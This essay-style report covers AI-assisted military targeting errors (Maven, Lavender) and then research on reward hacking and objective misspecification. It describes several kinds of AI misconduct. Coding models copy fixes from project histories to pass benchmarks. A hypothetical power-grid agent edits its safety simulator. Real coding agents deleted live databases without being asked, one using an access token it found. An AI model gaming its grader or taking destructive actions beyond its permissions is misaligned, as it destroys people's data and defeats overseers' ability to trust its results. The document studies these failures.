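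In Iran, much of the time AI saved seems to have gone into selecting more targets. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the campaign's speed and scale. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, called the time available for reviewing each target "exceedingly small" in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

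### How volume lets errors through

Suppose a command has *H* hours of review time and divides it equally among *N* targets, so that each gets *t* = *H*/*N* hours. A share *s* of the targets is wrong. A reviewer looking at a wrong target finds the error after *τ* hours on average, and is as likely to find it in the next minute as in any other. The chance that an error survives the review is then exp(−*t*/*τ*), and the expected number of wrong targets left on the list is

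*N* × *s* × exp(−*t*/*τ*)

The table uses 100 hours of review, an average of one hour to find an error, and 1% of targets wrong. All three numbers are illustrative.

| Targets | Review time for each | Wrong targets before review | Wrong targets after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour | 1 | about 0.4 |
| 300 | 20 minutes | 3 | about 2 |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 10 | about 9 |
| 3,000 | 2 minutes | 30 | about 29 |

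Going from 100 targets to 1,000 multiplies the surviving errors by about 25, because there are ten times as many errors to start with and each is about two and a half times as likely to get through. Reducing the number to 0.4 again would take about 3.3 hours of review per target, or 3,300 hours in total, which is more than ten times as many reviewers could provide.

The formula leaves out factors that could make the result better or worse. Reviewers could spend most of their time on targets close to homes or with old records, instead of dividing it equally. A longer list might contain a higher share of errors if planners put their best-documented targets first. The biggest assumption is that reviewers can find the error at all. If they only look at the record that contains it, *τ* is effectively infinite, and all ten wrong targets stay on the list however many hours of review the command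 adds.

AI could also shorten *τ*, for example by comparing each entry with recent pictures. If it cut the average time to find an error from an hour to six minutes, about four of the ten wrong targets would go undetected instead of nine. The share of strikes that were mistaken would then be the same as with the list of 100, but there would still be ten times as many mistaken strikes because the list is ten times as long.

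### The dispute over Maven's part at Minab

On 11 March 2026, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked into whether new technology caused the error, but that a common human mistake was more likely to blame. The Washington Post reported the same day that Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied precise coordinates and ranked them. But a former senior defense official warned against concluding that Maven was behind this strike, because the United States had been building target lists for a war with Iran for decades. "If it wasn't already on a target list, I would be surprised," the former official said of the site.

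A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images and for either missing public information about the school or failing to add it to the database. According to the article, the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the base at Minab was a fixed target that planners would have chosen in advance.

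Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for a system told to search, but it doesn't apply to one that takes the building's identity from the military database. Parts of the article also describe normal military practice, which may not have been followed for this target. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike and sent anything odd for computer analysis, but the article's experts didn't know whether anyone had requested that analysis.

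The reporting changed in September, when a Bloomberg investigation cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who said Maven had recommended the wrongly listed site for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier wars.

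Some staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's retelling of Bloomberg's reporting. The headline overstates AI's role, since the article presents AI as only one of several causes, along with staff cuts that had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

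Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a point about the data, which belongs to the military. But if users believed that Maven checked for old records, they should have been told that it didn't. Palantir and the Pentagon have since changed the software to look for such problems.

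On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed both Central Command and the CIA, said at a conference in India that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, and it is consistent with Bloomberg's reporting. Bloomberg described Maven as informing human decisions and did not report that the software ordered the attack.

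Much of the apparent conflict arises because the sources were answering different questions. The officials in March were asked where the mistake had come from, and the best evidence still points to a person failing to update a record. Bloomberg's sources were describing why nobody caught it. Both explanations can be true, since a person can fail to update a database, software can copy the outdated entry into a list of recommendations, and a commander can approve the list too quickly.

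Several facts would help settle how much the software mattered, but none is public:

- whether the building was on a target list before Maven recommended it
- whether Claude or another language model handled the entry
- who approved the target, and how long anyone spent looking at it

The reports about warnings are also hard to reconcile. CNN's sources said commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence. KEYT, a television station that carried one of CNN's articles, places these alerts "in critical databases". Bloomberg's sources said Maven failed to flag the problem. Perhaps the alerts were in the database and Maven didn't display them, or perhaps they gave only the age of the intelligence and staff expected Maven to detect contradictions in it.

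Even if Maven only repeated an old entry, it may have contributed by making so many first-day strikes possible. A command that could prepare only 100 targets might have struck a building on the edge of a provincial naval base later or not at all. But President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, so planners might have attacked the base on the first day anyway.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Crootof calls it a primary reason the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In her account, the ship's Aegis combat system marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet, and the crew fired despite contradictory data, such as the plane's size.

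The *Vincennes* case is less clear than that. The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. They were then in a gun battle with Iranian boats and expected an air attack. They would have done better to trust Aegis on that point. O'Connor also writes that later investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. The case therefore also fits confirmation bias, which played a part in both Afghan strikes.

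Experiments can separate the effect of bad advice from the stress of combat. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they were told came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

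Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. All could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on diagnosis, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

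Neither experiment involved choosing military targets, and the doctors could check the advice against a scan or a description of the patient. A commander approving a target from a summary may have nothing to check the summary against. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality".

At Minab, if Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff trusted Maven to do a check that it wasn't doing. Reviewers of the Belgrade target made much the same mistake without AI when they assumed somebody had properly located the building. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who had warned that the military undercounts misidentifications, told O'Connor that civilian harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up such errors.

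### Errors that the software adds

The record at Minab was wrong before any AI used it, but AI can also introduce false information. In the spring of 2026, American forces set out to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East, acting on an intelligence assessment that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An AI agent had misidentified the parts, and the military discovered the error and called off the boarding at the last minute, according to CNN reporting summarised in Democracy Now!'s *AI Agent Provides U.S. Military with False Intel Report on Chinese Ship* (2026).

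Maven's image recognition also makes mistakes. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The models have probably improved since then. These figures have little bearing on Minab, where the building's label came from a database.

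Even a correct detection can contribute to a wrong strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, people misidentified the occupants of a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

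Shabibi also examined the early use of Maven in Somalia, where the military introduced it in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The Intercept published a version titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The rise counts against the claim that AI had already made targeting safer, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the deaths, because the number of strikes that used it is still classified.

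Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026) that using several AI programs in sequence can add to the errors. If three programs each get 90 per cent of cases right, and each relies on the one before, all three will be right only about 73 per cent of the time, assuming their errors are independent.

### Lavender in Gaza

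Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that an AI system called Lavender produced the label that made a person in Gaza a target. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published his investigation in April 2024. The officers said Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A different system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

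The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Some had a job or communication habits similar to a militant's, and others shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

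One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in such roles. That check would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or a militant's cousin. Even if he had looked for any kind of error, he would have found only about one in 180 in that time, assuming an error takes an hour to find on average.

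The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the army's rules and international law. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their figures. But the army's reply mainly describes what analysts were supposed to do, while the officers described what they did under pressure to produce more targets, so both descriptions could be accurate.

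The officers also described strikes on homes that the targets had already left. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked man entered his family's home, where the army often chose to bomb him. Sometimes hours passed between the alert and the attack, and nobody checked again that he was there. In some cases he had left, and the bomb killed his family. Some American officers suspected that their reports on Iraqi leaders in 2003 had also gone out of date within hours.

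## AI systems that optimise the wrong objective

The people who planned the strike on Minab apparently wanted to hit a naval base, so correct information would have changed their choice of target. An AI system can have correct information and still do harm if its developers have trained it towards a goal that differs from what they want. Unlike a missile, it can also search many possible actions for the one that scores highest on that goal.

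Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that score. The program's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. When the reward is only a proxy for the designers' goal, the program may engage in *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in a way that defeats that goal.

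### Stopping a car to speed up traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of whether more capable programs hack their rewards more. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true objectives in four simulations, trained programs on each proxy, and scored the results on the true objective.

Some proxies gave too little weight to a consideration such as the discomfort and pollution caused by sharp acceleration. Others measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in too small an area. The researchers varied capability mainly by making the programs' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. In some simulations they also trained the programs for longer, allowed finer control of a car, or supplied better data on infections.

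In one simulation, a program controlled self-driving cars joining a motorway full of human drivers. The true objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks stopped their cars before the junction. Motorway traffic then flowed freely and the average speed rose, but the average commute became longer because the people in the stopped cars got nowhere.

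The table gives one proxy from each simulation.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | What larger networks did | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Rewarded speed instead of short commutes | Kept their cars from merging | Fell suddenly |
| Pandemic policy | Ignored political cost | Imposed restrictions before the public saw much illness | Fell suddenly |
| Insulin dosing | Ignored the cost of treatment | Gave more insulin, at a higher total cost | Fell, but not suddenly |
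| Riverraid, an Atari game | Rewarded survival and penalised shooting | Survived longer and so earned more points | Did not fall |

Larger networks did worse on the true objective with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. A flawed proxy therefore doesn't always do damage. The researchers designed the flaws themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real objectives fail. The insulin result depends on the patient, since someone who cares more about health than money would prefer the larger network's treatment.

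The sudden drops are the more worrying result, because a developer who tested a series of small networks would have had little warning of them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a trusted one. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50.

### How selection first helps and then hurts

The effect is more gradual in language models. To train a chatbot, developers often build a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of taking this optimisation too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy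 models on its choices.

In the simplest method, best-of-*n*, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger *n* means stronger selection. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the selected answers differ, as a probability distribution, from the chatbot's usual ones. For best-of-*n* it is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Let *d* be the square root of this number. Gao and colleagues found that the true score, measured from a starting point of zero, follows the curve

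R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α is the initial rate at which selection improves the answers, and β is how quickly the proxy's flaws cancel the improvement. The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, so the score peaks at *d* = α/2β. At twice that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the answers are worse than with no selection.

The next table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values.

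| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| about 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy's score keeps rising throughout the table, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the peak. The researchers chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

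Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because strong selection picks answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores even after they become tedious. Ordinary random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the decline, because stronger selection would still improve the answers, though they would be less good than their scores suggest.

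More preference data moves the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)))

K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons in the data, σ is the spread in answer quality, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling without more data. With *p* = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the ceiling by only about 8 per cent. Results from experiments with real reward models fitted the square root of the logarithm well.

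Gao and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that more capable systems hack more. They compared two sizes of chatbot, and the true score of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are limited evidence, and the researchers doubted that either model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. The result also suggests that a larger model can perform better without searching harder for flaws in the proxy. The larger chatbot wrote better answers to begin with, whereas a larger network in the motorway simulation could find strategies that a small one couldn't.

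### Coding models that look up the answer

Developers train and test today's models on many programming tasks that are graded by software. In a typical task, the model must fix a real bug from a public project. The project's version history sometimes contains the fix that human programmers wrote, and a model that copies it will pass the tests.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts for the data company Scale AI. They counted a violation only if they had evidence that the agent knowingly chose a specific shortcut and that the shortcut affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. The table shows the share of passed tasks on SWEBench Pro, a coding benchmark, that had at least one violation.

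| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rise fits the theory that better models find more flaws, but the fall seems to contradict it. A small part of the fall is an artefact, because a model that stops cheating may fail the task, and failed tasks aren't counted. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rate still fell from 67 to 11 per cent. However, the models did not all have the same access to the internet and to the projects' histories, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment.

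Other evidence makes a real improvement more plausible. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a test of eight models on twenty programming tasks, concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones. However, at least one of the eight models appeared to try to cheat on eighteen of the tasks, and more models tended to do so on the harder ones.

Opportunity also affects how often models hack their rewards. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 did so in 30.4 per cent of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7 per cent on another. Luo and colleagues note that one possible reason is that o3 could see how the first set was scored.

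Training seems to matter at least as much as ability. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5 per cent of the tasks without a single exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits 13.9 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a related model trained without the same reinforcement learning, used them 0.6 per cent of the time. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this comparison but draws no general conclusion about scale from such rates.

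A model still seems to need a certain level of ability to find and use a flaw. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in its test environment, hacking appeared only in models above a certain size. Training has a large influence on whether a model with enough ability hacks.

### What happens to values that the objective omits

A proxy can fail because of what it leaves out, even if it measures everything it covers correctly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, only some of which appear in the system's objective. People always want more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means reducing another.

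Their example is a system that ranks posts on a website. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, and because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement.

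Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can go below zero. The true value is 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, which it is scored on, the true value rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5. The system's score is then 10 out of a possible 14.1, so it continues. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The true value is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

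Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this outcome is general. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its objective is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could still trade a little of it for more of an attribute the objective includes, so it would not have settled.

The size of the loss depends on how low the minimum is. A second theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited loss. For any level of true value, the possible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while people stay that well off. Under this condition, optimisation eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the website example it can't, because the attributes stop at zero.

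The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes. In the same model, a person who changes the objective at regular intervals can end up better off, so a mistake in the original objective does not have to be permanent.

### Catastrophe from competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a lower bound on how much people would have to tell a very capable system to make its objective safe. They consider a fixed objective that scores outcomes regardless of how the system brings them about, and a system that knows its environment well enough to maximise the score.

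The researchers define catastrophe by comparing two robots. An untrained robot knows nothing about the world or what people want, so it falls over and leaves things much as they were. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, which would be far worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes. The researchers write that catastrophic risk "arises due to extraordinary competence rather than incompetence."

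One of their examples is a coding agent that runs software for a power grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator to keep its code passing. An incompetent agent couldn't get such changes accepted.

To stay above the threshold *V*, the objective must contain at least this much information about what people want:

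bits ≥ (1/*p*) × D(*V* ‖ *q*)

Here *q* is roughly the value people get when the system pursues an arbitrary goal, and *p* is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome. D is the KL divergence between the flips of two coins that land heads with probabilities *V* and *q*. The factor 1/*p* appears because many good outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify enough of them for at least one to be achievable.

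If *V* = 0.5, *q* = 0.001 and *p* is one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the objective needs at least 4 billion bits. A yes-or-no judgement carries at most one bit, so people would have to give at least 4 billion judgements if they had no other way to convey their preferences. That is more than 13,000 times the largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' experiments. But 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte, and ordinary text contains a good deal of information about what people value.

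Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher, since specifying one outcome might take terabytes and an objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem's practical importance depends on these figures, which are guesses because nobody has measured *p* or *q* for a real system.

The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. This is unrealistic, since a person who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second version lets the system generalise within groups of equally good outcomes, but the researchers argue that the requirement could still be enormous. Neither version covers a system that people keep correcting. Many current models stop learning before release and don't explicitly maximise anything in use, and the theory leaves open whether such models are safe.

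Even an objective with very little information about people's wishes can still make them better off than an ignorant system would, if the system optimises it weakly enough. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof requires only that some of the policies that look equally good to an ignorant system turn out better than others. It shows that a safe amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it in practice.

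Their method penalises the system for moving away from its original behaviour. Developers already use similar penalties for language models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings.

### A guarantee that testing can't provide

Under one simple condition, even a perfect optimiser can't do much harm with a flawed proxy. Let V(*x*) be the true value of a policy *x* and P(*x*) its proxy score, and suppose the two differ by at most ε for every available policy. Let *a* be the policy with the highest proxy score and *b* the one with the highest true value. Then

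V(*a*) ≥ P(*a*) − ε ≥ P(*b*) − ε ≥ V(*b*) − 2ε

The first step holds because the proxy overstates *a* by at most ε, the second because no policy has a higher proxy score than *a*, and the third because the proxy understates *b* by at most ε. The loss from choosing by the proxy is therefore at most 2ε. If a proxy on a scale of 0 to 100 is never wrong by more than 3 points, the loss is at most 6 points.

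The proxy has to be accurate for every policy, and tests can't establish that it is. Suppose there are a million policies, and the proxy is exactly right about 999,990 of them, which are worth between 40 and 60. The other ten are worth nothing, but the proxy gives them 100, so its average error is a thousandth of a point. A developer who tests 1,000 policies at random has a 99 per cent chance of missing all ten and measuring no error, but an optimiser that compares all million will choose one of the ten every time.

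A weaker optimiser would probably be harmless. If it compares *n* policies drawn at random, it meets at least one of the ten with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

This is about 0.1% for 100 policies, 63% for 100,000, and almost 100% for a million. As the search gets stronger, the result improves from about 50 towards 60, then drops to zero. Some of the sudden drops in the 2022 simulations may have happened this way, since the larger networks could reach strategies that the smaller ones never found.

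The developer would need about 300,000 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the ten bad policies. Examining the policy that the optimiser chose would take much less work, as long as somebody can measure its true value.

Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy and the true value are strongly correlated. Pan and colleagues found it in cases where the two had a clearly positive correlation, both early in training and at the end. The pairs with the highest correlations did not lead to hacking, which is somewhat reassuring.

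### Where the comparison with strikes breaks down

If 1 per cent of aim points are wrong, a perfectly accurate weapon puts only 1 per cent of bombs on the wrong buildings. In the example with a million policies, the proxy is wrong about only 0.001 per cent of them, yet a strong optimiser picks a bad one every time. This is because the optimiser tends to select the policies whose value the proxy overstates, whereas a missile hits a mislabelled building only if somebody has chosen it as a target.

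*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes this kind of search in text-based games with deliberate loopholes. Three of the five models tested used the loopholes when they could remember earlier games. They often needed several wins and losses to discover a loophole, but after using it once they almost always used it again.

When one loophole is closed, a model may find another. In one coding task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the protected material in the project's history. In one of seven new attempts, the model found a second copy elsewhere on the system, which they also had to remove.

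People and optimisers also respond differently when they learn that an objective is mistaken. An officer who learns that the target is a school wants to stop, because the purpose of the strike was to hit the enemy. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target tried to warn others for the same reason. A system that only maximises a score has no reason to stop when it learns that the score is flawed, and it may even use that information. In *Coding or Cheating?*, one model reasoned that it was probably taking a benchmark test and that the original fix might therefore still be in the stored files.

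*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this more directly by changing what models believed about the grader's preferences. Models trained to hack rewards shifted their behaviour towards those preferences more than unmodified models did. This training therefore seems to make models more inclined to do whatever earns the reward, as well as teaching them a particular trick.

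But the contrast is less sharp in practice. Today's language models learn from much human writing and feedback, and many decline shortcuts they could take. An AI agent with a sound goal but false information is closer to the misinformed officer than to the optimiser. Officers don't always stop, either. According to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the strike on Minab.

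A military organisation can also optimise a proxy. If a command judges its staff by how many targets they approve, staff will favour the entries that are quickest to approve, and an outdated entry that nobody has questioned may be among them. Wrong targets could then make up a larger share of the strikes than of the database, as they would with an AI optimiser. Israeli officers described pressure to produce more targets in Gaza, but nobody has published the data needed to test for this effect there or in Iran.

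### Consistent and random errors

The theory above assumes that a capable system pursues its objective consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether real models fail that way. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, like the effect of a rifle's bent sight, and variance is the scatter between attempts. The researchers defined *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes are entirely random scores 1.

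The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were random. This was true even when comparing different attempts at the same question.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat more random errors on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, as if the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

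The blogger RobertM disputed this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One objection was that a ratio is little guide to danger. A model with a squared bias of 40 and a variance of 10 has an error-incoherence of 20 per cent. A better model, with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, has an error-incoherence of 80 per cent, although it has less of both kinds of error. RobertM also pointed out that larger models were equally or more consistent in most of the experiments, and thought the results justified no conclusions about superintelligent systems.

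Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it. He defended the paper, saying that the effect of longer tasks was extremely robust and that measured trends predict future systems better than thought experiments do. He also argued that a model with mostly random errors would be less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently, unless its developers had trained it towards that goal.

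*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on longer reasoning. Perhaps a long argument can support more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. The question would then explain why longer reasoning goes with more varied answers, whichever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the random share mixes at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

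Sohl-Dickstein's exception matters most when the objective is wrong. The tasks in the study had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives were not meaningfully wrong. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. As models improve, the first part and the variance should both shrink, and they worry that the second part would then dominate, as target errors do once weapons are accurate.

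Random errors are also easier to remove than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. Asking a model with a wrong objective ten times would likewise leave the error in place, as would sending a bad target file to ten reviewers who all consult the same database.

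## Software agents acting on false information

An AI agent with an acceptable goal can still do damage if it is wrong about the situation. This is the closest software counterpart to a strike on an outdated target. The best-documented cases involve coding agents, which use a language model to write code and run commands on a developer's systems. In 2026, several coding agents deleted live data while cleaning up or repairing something else.

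### Three deletions

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online school for data engineers. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud systems and records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the cloud as empty and started building a second copy of everything. He later published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in his newsletter alexeyondata.

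Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the new systems with the old ones. When the agent unpacked the old file, it replaced the current one, so the state file now described the live school, including two and a half years of students' work. The agent then chose a command that deletes everything the state file described, because this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates separately. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run.

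The old file described the school correctly. The mistake was to treat the file as a list of duplicates, so the case resembles a mislabelled target more than stale data.

The second case involved PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, which held the live database, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would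 affect only staging and had not checked.

Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis, which may be a plausible story composed afterwards. The false assumption explains why the agent destroyed live data, but not why it was deleting anything. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent's rules prohibited running destructive commands without a request.

In the third case, on 28 July, a developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database toolkit, that needs a "shadow database" for scratch work. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, by Madden of Prisma (2026), explains that the toolkit empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma wiped all 22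 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated folder. Two tables disappeared because the folder had never included them.

In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) describes this as mistaking the live database for a temporary one. The agent might instead have known which database it was but overlooked that Prisma would empty it. People make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi reported running the same kind of command on a live database and losing every table.

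| | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Personal website |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent could do | Run Terraform commands without approval | Anything in the Railway account, using a token created to manage domain names | Run commands and change the live database |
| Speed | About an hour after work began | Nine seconds for the deletion | About ten minutes into the session |
| Missing check | Reading the list of systems to be deleted | Finding out which environments used the volume | Comparing the addresses of the live and shadow databases |
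| Recovery | The whole database, after 24 hours | All the data, by 27 April | Most of the content, from backups and other sources |

At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the deletion also removed the backups the owners could see. Each recovered its data only because its cloud provider could still restore it, whereas a missile strike cannot be reversed.

Weaker evidence comes from a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it treated links to other locations as ordinary folders and followed them into the developer's live files.

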